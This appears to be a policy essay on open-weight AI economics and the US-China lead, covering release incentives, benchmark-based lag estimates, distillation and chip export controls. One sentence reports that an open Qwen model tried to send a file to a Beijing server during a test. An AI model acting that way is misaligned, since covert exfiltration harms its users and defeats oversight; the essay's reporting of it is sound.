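Chinese companies' plans are unsettled. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November 2026 that the company might lower its long-term targets for building data centres because governments were changing their rules on computing power (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). On the same call, Wu said that Chinese computing power was "developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global, *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, 2026). Alibaba makes its own AI chips, so he has a reason to promote them.

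If building at scale matters more than being first, the United States has the advantage on present figures, and it is also ahead in models. People who argue that scale matters more often mean it as a warning that China will win. That would follow only if chips stopped being the scarcest input. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry quoted by the Lowy Institute, likewise says China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck". He wants America to use the time until then to build power stations and revive its manufacturing.

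### Whether scale and being first can be separated

Scale may be how a developer gets to be first, in which case the two are not competing goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trailed the United States mainly because it had less compute. He said the largest American models used 800 billion of their weights at a time, while Chinese developers could manage only tens of billions. He thought the shortage also made them lose talent, because researchers have less chance to learn at a laboratory that has the chips for only a few experiments, and the best researchers go where there are more chips. If he is right, the country that builds the most data centres to serve customers will probably also make the next breakthrough.

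The record partly supports Liang. Goujon and colleagues note that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 has been American, as measured by an index combining more than 50 benchmarks. But China spends a tenth as much as the United States, and it would be much further behind if compute alone determined progress. More compute makes a developer more likely to be first, but does much less to stop others from following.

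Another objection is that whoever is first may keep its customers. Ding accepts that the country that pioneers a technology gets a head start in adopting it, because much of the necessary know-how exists only where people developed it. American companies already run most of the world's social media and business software outside China. They can offer those users an AI model without asking them to install anything, and use what they learn to improve it. However, most of these companies had their users long before they had a language model. Their position is an argument for wide distribution, which a company can exploit even if it is second or third to release a model.

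Data centres may lock customers in more than models do. A country that has built one around Nvidia's chips will probably keep using them for years. Only the United States can currently supply AI infrastructure at scale, and Goujon and colleagues see the years to 2030 as its chance to become established in other countries before China can compete. Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of its chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but the deals fell through under American pressure. If this window matters, being early is still important, but in construction rather than research.

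Customers know about this danger too. When the American government's restrictions led Anthropic to shut off Fable for all its users, days after release, companies and governments abroad saw how suddenly they could lose a model they depended on. Many businesses now combine frontier models with cheap open-weight ones, as the July letter describes. This makes it harder for any one developer to lock them in, whether that developer was first or is the biggest.

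## Whether leading developers gain or lose by releasing weights

A government may value a widely used open model even if the model earns no money, but its developer still has to pay for the next round of training. Whether the developer gains by publishing the weights depends mostly on what else it sells. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing or advertising can often gain. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to the best model usually loses by publishing that model, though it may gain by publishing a weaker one. A challenger with few customers has little to lose from release, but will have more to lose if it gains customers.

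### What a developer gains and gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights gets back mostly ideas and tools, such as software that runs the model faster or a retraining method it can copy. The owner of an open-source program can also add outsiders' corrections to the next version, but nobody can fix a few of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights by hand and send them back.

Releasing weights also attracts investors and talent, as Webster noted, and the benefit can come quickly. Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after an American government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable, and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Z.ai's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, although investors may have cared more about Fable's shutdown than about the weights.

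Developers that release weights usually gain most from selling other products. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so making one cheaper raises demand for the other, as cheap printers do for ink. A free model is a complement to the chips and data centres that run it. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. An article in Lawfare compares Chinese open weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Both help the supplier enter a market, and neither is much use without the other products around it.

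The most obvious loss is revenue from the model itself. Once anyone can run it, the developer has to compete with hosts that did not pay to train it. Rivals can also build on it for free. When Cursor launched its Composer 2 model to more than a million daily users in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, recounts that an independent developer found the connection within hours. Without that discovery, Moonshot would have received no publicity for helping a company worth nearly $50 billion sell a product.

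A release is also final, so a developer that misjudges the market can be stricter only with its next model.

### When release pays

For a model that already exists, release pays when:

*added profit on related products > lost model profit + cost of strengthened rivals*

Gains from related products include all the income the company earns because the model is public, such as chip sales, cloud rentals, advertising and licence fees. They also include savings from outside improvements and easier hiring. The cost of strengthened rivals is the profit the company loses elsewhere because competitors learned from the model.

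The table applies this condition to three imaginary companies. All the numbers are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Chip seller | Company living on model access | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added profit on related products | 1,200 | 500 | 80 |
| Lost model profit | 40 | 3,800 | 20 |
| Cost of strengthened rivals | 200 | 700 | 10 |
| Result of release | +960 | −4,000 | +50 |

The chip seller gains $2 billion in chip sales and keeps 60% of that as profit. It sells little access to its own model, so it has almost no such sales to lose. It loses $200 million because other chipmakers adapt their products to the same free model.

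The company that relies on selling model access starts with $10 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion on serving customers. After it releases the weights, 40% of its customers move to other hosts, and it has to cut prices by 30% to keep the rest. Its revenue falls to $4.2 billion and its serving costs to $3 billion, so its profit drops from $5 billion to $1.2 billion. Selling more coding tools and support replaces far less than the lost $3.8 billion.

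The challenger earns a profit of $40 million a year from access to its model and loses half of it by releasing the weights. Release still pays because its other gains, including licence fees and customers who had never heard of it before, exceed the cost of strengthened rivals by $70 million a year. If its profit from access rose above $140 million a year and these other amounts stayed the same, it would lose more than $70 million by releasing the weights, and release would no longer pay. A company can therefore sincerely favour open weights when it is small and have good reason to stop publishing them later.

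Whether a company gains or loses also depends on which model it releases and what its competitors have already published. If a company that relies on selling access releases an older or smaller model that few customers pay for, it loses little revenue and reveals little to its rivals. If customers can already download a rival's model that is just as good, many will leave whether or not the company publishes its own, so keeping the weights closed protects less profit.

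The condition also leaves out the cost of training, because the company has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to publish. If training cost $500 million, the challenger's extra $50 million would not cover it. The challenger would need investors, a government or a richer parent company to pay the rest, and they would eventually want a return.

### Meta's retreat and return

Meta should have little to lose by releasing weights, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in July 2024 in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which Lambert's (2026) *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* recommends as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta publishes models. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also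 wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. He was not very worried about helping rivals, because he expected competition to remain so close that publishing one model would not give away a large advantage.

Meta then became less open, although it was still an advertising company. The timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists four Llama releases between February 2023 and July 2024 and nothing from Meta in the following two years. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, its first model after an expensive overhaul of its AI research, and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares jumped 6%, although investors were reacting to the new model as well as to the decision to keep it closed.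 Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Llama had middling results with users and in independent rankings, and that Zuckerberg promised new open models.

According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026), Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August and said it would release those of a more advanced Muse Spark model within weeks. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence. Meta had trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, so it could share some of the larger model's abilities without releasing that model's weights. The promise about Spark was more surprising because, as Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes, Meta made it only five days after launching that version, Muse Spark 1.2, with closed weights and no plan to open them.

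Meta's source of income was the same in April and August, so it cannot explain both decisions. Meta's competitive position is a better explanation. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that the company wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors that it was still competitive. Openness would also set Meta apart from closed rivals and give it a political argument for support from users and the government. Futurum Group sees openness as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that the company does not control. Meta could gain all of these benefits without having the best model, and most are worth more to a company that lacks it.

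### OpenAI's choice of what to give away

OpenAI has made its money mainly by selling access to its models, so releasing the weights of its best model would cost it a lot of revenue. In August 2025 it instead released the weights of two gpt-oss models, and two days later it launched GPT-5, its closed flagship. OpenAI said the larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of its smaller commercial models, so customers who wanted the best model available still had to pay.

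The release gave OpenAI a product for customers who would not send their data to an outside company, and gave developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. It also came two weeks after the Trump administration called for leading American open models. These were useful gains for a model that OpenAI could not have charged much for. But OpenAI does not seem to have found them useful enough to make open release a habit, and Lambert lists no other key open-weight model from the company in the following year. Google similarly publishes its small Gemma models but keeps its best Gemini models closed.

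### Moonshot's attempt to earn money from an open model

Moonshot is much closer to the challenger in the example, but it has begun to look for ways to charge. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 let companies use the model freely, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently, as Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The K3 licence a year later goes further by requiring companies that host the model to sign an agreement with Moonshot at a much lower level of revenue.

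According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, Moonshot will probably get a share of the revenue from these agreements. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally for free. This arrangement lets Moonshot keep most of the benefits of adoption while recovering some of the revenue that would otherwise go to hosts, which suits a company that expects to go public. It may also explain why most hosts matched Moonshot's price on K3's first day, since a host that pays Moonshot has less room to undercut it. The high cost of running such a large model could also explain the matching prices.

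The new licence makes Moonshot easier to sanction, because Washington can forbid an American host to pay a Chinese company. Interconnected warns that this new risk comes from Moonshot's search for revenue. Licences are also hard to enforce. Yuskeselieva argues that when companies use a model through a cloud service, their licence obligations still apply in theory but become almost invisible in practice.

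### How far open models have forced prices down

Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, estimates that Chinese models offer something like 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. He thinks this challenges the bet that OpenAI and Anthropic have made, which is that they can charge enough to recover the enormous cost of data centres and training. The comparison between K3 and Fable fits his description. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the two within two points of each other on a combined benchmark index, with K3 at 30% of the price. (Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source.)

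Mozilla also found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Open models, better chips and competition between closed developers all contributed. The fall shows that a developer can charge a high price for a given level of ability only briefly. It has to keep improving its best model to keep its prices up, and it loses less by releasing a model's weights as the model ages.

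Open developers have to cover their costs too. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in list price for an open model. Other hosts can run the same weights, so the rise will last only if their costs are similar to DeepSeek's. Closed models can also be cheap. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for the closed Qwen4-Max, less than a third of K3's launch price. Comparing prices per token can mislead, though, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same work. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that on one of Alibaba's internal tests the average task cost $1.67 with Qwen4-Max and $4.43 with its predecessor.

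Market share varies widely by customer. Another article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Among American enterprises, however, three providers account for about 88% of the use of AI through APIs in finished products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). That article, written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, offers the figure as a reason to use open-weight models. The figure excludes companies that run open models on their own machines.

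A developer's share of tokens can also differ from its share of revenue. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens at a fifth of the price of other models, they would bring in only about 24% of the revenue. A developer with a minority of the tokens can therefore earn most of the revenue, as long as its customers think its models are worth the higher price.

Many customers still pay for closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July that businesses kept paying Anthropic premium prices, and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI. The valuation came before K3, so it does not show how investors judged the new competition. Customers may stay partly because closed developers spare them work on tools and infrastructure. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached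 production, where a company's customers or staff rely on them, 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools more than a lack of ability, and the developers' most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure.

Price competition has taken a large part of the market from closed developers but has not destroyed their business. They are most vulnerable when a task is routine and the customer can run a model well, and much less vulnerable when the customer needs the best model or does not want to run one.

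### Whether developers close their models as they catch up

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that smaller versions would be available soon. Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models, so the launch looked like a sign that Chinese companies stop releasing weights once they have something valuable to sell.

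Alibaba has usually kept the weights of its leading models closed. It withheld those of Qwen3-Max in 2025 while publishing smaller models, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists three more of its leading models from 2026 with closed weights, and adds that Alibaba had begun to charge for its coding tool, Qwen Code. Alibaba made an exception after Moonshot released K3. It announced Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and published the weights within a week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Quartz (2026) noted that Alibaba had never before opened a model of this size, 2.4 trillion parameters. In November, Alibaba went back to closed weights with Qwen4-Max, which is just as large.

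The exception makes sense if K3 had changed what Alibaba stood to lose. Customers could already download a very good Chinese model, so closed weights would have protected little revenue, and Alibaba risked losing developers to Moonshot. Alibaba's return to closed weights is harder to explain, because Qwen4-Max was not clearly ahead of the competition. Stan reports that it narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test but scored 48.5 on another, compared with 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1.

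Alibaba's cloud business may explain its decisions about releasing weights. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and plans 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report. It should therefore gain from giving models away, but only if users run them on its machines. Airbnb, for example, does not. Customers who want Qwen4-Max, however, have to buy it from Alibaba.

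Safety may also have influenced the decision. In October the Canadian company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills. The company would have had reason to do this whether or not it published the weights, but a published model would have been much harder to correct.

China's government may decide whether its companies release weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026), also carried by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that openness and security will be harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and had considered barring the models' public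 release. In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote later that month that the proposal "signaled a potential shift" in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

The draft does not ban open release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, with simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft exempts technology that is already public and access through APIs, websites and apps. A company could therefore sell foreigners access to a closed model without a licence, but might need one to publish the weights. This encourages companies to keep models closed even if officials approve most applications.

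Moonshot has not yet followed Alibaba. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the draft controls appeared. So being near the frontier does not by itself make a company close its models. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models once it began to sell access to them, Meta closed Muse Spark when it hoped to compete at the top, and Alibaba has a cloud business to support. Moonshot also has a strong model, but it lacks the chips to serve all its customers and still needs other companies to serve the rest. Its position would change if it got enough chips, or if its new shareholders wanted more of the revenue.

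### Commercial motives on each side

Anthropic's critics say it opposes open weights to protect its business. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", and David Sacks accused the company of trying to "kneecap" open source. The Next Web says Anthropic can claim more direct harm than its rivals can, because the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3.

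The Next Web also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government's order forced Fable off the market in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same abilities, so the restriction did little good. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument against banning Chinese models. But Anthropic was asking to sell a model it could still monitor and withdraw, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The Next Web accepts that this position is coherent, but agrees with Gurley that it is very convenient.

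Revenue does not fully explain Anthropic's stance, though. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, and both signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Signing did not oblige them to publish anything, and it protected their right to release small models when that suited them. Anthropic could have signed with as little obligation and avoided a good deal of abuse. Its decision not to sign is some evidence of conviction, or at least of a stronger fear of open competitors. Anthropic has also asked for testing that would apply to its own models.

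The same suspicion applies to Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights and would sell more chips if it succeeded. Cloud companies can charge for running any open model without paying to train it. Many customers will need this service because running a large model takes skill. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, warns that customers who pay someone else to manage an open model give up some of the independence they chose it for. Microsoft and Amazon can also profit from closed models, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

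Nvidia's interest in open weights has limits too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports that open weights can help Chinese chipmakers with some of their problems, and describes a Chinese view that domestic chips are quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from its CUDA software. If the best open models began to run better on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's, publishing them would help a competitor. If Nvidia still supported open weights then, its support would be stronger evidence of principle than it is now.

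The critics also have interests at stake. Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote that the absence of a signature was "far more interesting" than the names on the letter, founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that makes open models. Sacks and Gurley are investors in technology companies, many of which would benefit from cheaper AI. A ban might not even help the closed developers. Axios points out that open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce their profits, but that restrictions could also hurt them by raising the cost of AI and slowing its adoption.

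## How large the lead is and what shortens it

A company or country keeps its lead only until a rival has a model as good. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Analysts then placed K3 anywhere from slightly ahead of American models to more than seven months behind them, mostly because they used different tests.

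### How a score becomes a number of months

The usual way to measure the lead is to find the day a leading model first matched the follower's score and count the days from then until the follower's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for the main open-weight models since 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high.

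A gap of this kind grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind. A gap measured on release day therefore makes followers look closer than they usually are. Using the date the weights were published instead of the launch date makes them look a little further behind, because Moonshot sells access to its models before it publishes them. Raschka found K3 to be 95 days behind, and 11 of those days fell between its launch and the release of its weights.

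Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead averaged the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks and has a margin of error, so Epoch counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months.

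Another way to estimate the lead is to divide the gap in scores by the rate of progress. On Epoch AI's index, open models trailed by an average of 8 points in those five months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals almost seven months of progress. Mozilla made a similar estimate from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they would have needed about 4.4 months to pull that far ahead.

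None of these figures predicts how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. But the analyst projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview on that index until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The projected gap matters more to anyone preparing for what followers will soon be able to do, but it is much less certain. The analyst's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' main index, but never on Epoch's.

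### Why the answer depends on the test

K3 beat every American model at front-end coding when it launched. By scaling01's calculations, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems, both of which K3 was good at, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 had not caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

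Government testers got similarly varied results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks but more than seven months behind on a long simulated attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of abilities and put the model about eight months behind.

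Developers can also train a model on problems like those in public benchmarks, which can raise its scores without making it much better at ordinary work. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Part of the difference may arise because the two sets of benchmarks cover different things. Still, Epoch cites similar evidence and warns that its own four-month estimate may be too low.

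Benchmarks also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, found that DeepSeek V3 had practically matched GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on tests from that period. But OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model to reason in steps, that September, and the frontier had moved on to harder problems. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks.

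Analysts can only test models they have access to. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company released it in April, and then only to selected partners. In scaling01's view, K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were holding back their strongest models, and more thorough safety testing in the United States may hide another month of the lead. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but the known examples are American.

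Comparing models at equal token counts can make the gap look larger than it is in practice, because the open models cost less to run. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could run the open models for longer or more often, and might make up some of the difference.

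### The latest estimates

AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind overall on cyber skills. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI based the July estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding security flaws and cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a longer test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thought would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

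Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, raised fears that the gap was closing. In September, Anthropic researchers reported that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. But Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on an index of cyber tests (reported in October by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 was evidently a large advance, but closed models had advanced too.

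In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated attacks.

| Comparison | Date or period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models with best closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
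| The same | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open model with best closed models, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open models with closed models, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| The same | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Chinese models with American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
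| DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States, though people often confuse them because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones American. Chinese closed models such as Qwen4-Max count only towards the national gap, and American and French open models count only towards the open-closed gap. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It had earlier put the average gap between open and closed models at three months, for a period that ended in October 2025.

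If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, open models would immediately fall further behind, but China would not. In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro. An American business that wanted an open model but could not use a Chinese one would therefore have to accept a less capable model.

### Published research and former staff

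Followers can skip much of the work the leader had to do. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design almost all language models still use, and for several years the leading American companies explained their methods in detail. They now publish much less, and some of the most useful papers come from China. Moonshot, for example, started from DeepSeek's published design for V3 when it built Kimi K2.

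A developer also helps its competitors just by showing that an idea works. OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Raschka found that DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 130 days later. DeepSeek then published the weights and an account of its method, which helped other developers. Export controls and licences can't prevent competitors from learning that an idea works, which a developer can do only by keeping the product secret.

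New employees can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which expensive experiments failed. Tencent, for instance, hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its AI research. The number of months such a person saves is very hard to measure. Researchers also leave companies that are short of chips, as DeepSeek's founder complained, so these moves may sometimes help the leader.

### How distillation works

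Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model without ever having its weights. It usually involves four steps:

1. The follower collects a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce answers like the ones it kept.

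The follower can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers, and train on the grades. Either way, the follower saves compute, because a model that learns by trial and error may need many attempts to find one good solution to a hard problem, whereas distillation supplies the solution straight away.

The method requires the follower to start with a capable model and enough chips to train it. That model mainly learns the kinds of task the follower asked the stronger model about. The stronger model's owner can also limit the method by hiding the reasoning behind the answers or closing suspicious accounts.

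### How much Chinese progress comes from distillation

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. The House committees conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. They say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. They also complain that American firms openly sell training data to Chinese developers. Beijing denies the extraction charge. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the companies it accuses, and the committees want tougher measures against China.

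K3's uneven results are some evidence for distillation. The Decoder suggested that the model's weakness at hacking fits the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. Fable has safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company that copied its answers would presumably get few useful examples of hacking. But according to CAISI, the estimate of K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 may also have been weak at hacking because Moonshot put less effort into it. The weakness did not last, since K3.1 Pro was matching Mythos 5 a few months later.

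The timing of China's progress also hints at distillation. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since the second half of 2025, despite having less compute. The analyst considered whether large-scale distillation had begun around then, but thought the trend was weak evidence for that date. Catching up is easier than going first, the index tests skills that developers can easily train for, and the comparison focused on the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest.

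Other evidence points to independent work. Gaps of a few months predate the present accusations and aren't unique to Chinese models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed model in July 2024, by Raschka's count. K3 also outscored Fable on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and matched it at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. A model that had only imitated Fable would be unlikely to do this, although Moonshot could have used distillation first and its own training afterwards. GLM-5.3 is a harder case for Amodei's explanation because Z.ai had no ordinary access to Mythos Preview, though it could have learned something from GPT-5.5, which was publicly available and about as good at hacking.

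Chinese companies also get a lot out of their chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Less than six months after GPT-5 came out, K2.5 was within two points of it on Epoch's index. Clever engineering or distillation could explain this, since both save compute. Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative.

Distillation has probably shortened the gap, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The best test would be to stop it. If American developers shut out the fraudulent accounts and Chinese models then fell steadily further behind, Amodei's explanation would look much stronger. But the United States has begun to cut off access to chips, and doing both at once would make the result hard to interpret.

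### Chips obtained despite export controls

China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which belongs to SpaceX.

Some chips reach China anyway. Trade data described in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. That would be a lot for one Chinese developer but not for the American industry, since Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which until recently let them train on hardware they could not import.

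Since 19 November, a US rule has restricted the rentals by requiring companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to the rentals entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). That report relied on unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to stress the damage. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

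Slower releases would lengthen the average gap even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a developer is two months behind at each release. If it releases a model every six months, the gap grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. With 12 months between releases, the gap grows to 14 months and averages eight. In practice, each model would probably also be weaker, because the developer would have had less compute for experiments.

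It is hard to tell how well export controls have worked so far. AISI's figures show open models, most of them Chinese, narrowing the gap in cyber skills while the controls were in force. But the controls had large gaps, and China might have caught up completely without them. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. In July Google was behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, although it had far more chips than any of their developers. The controls have most likely preserved part of the lead, and the new rule will be a better test of how much, provided officials can find out who is renting the chips.

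### How much of the catching up open release explains

American companies have not published the weights of their best models, so Chinese developers cannot have used those weights to reach the frontier. The models American companies did publish were often weaker than those China already had. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the larger version scored 141 on Epoch's index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 had scored 146 the month before, and GPT-5, which OpenAI kept closed, scored 150. A Chinese company might have learned some engineering ideas from gpt-oss, but it could not have used the model to overtake Qwen.

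Released weights have done more for companies further behind, such as Cursor, and for Chinese developers that build on one another's models.

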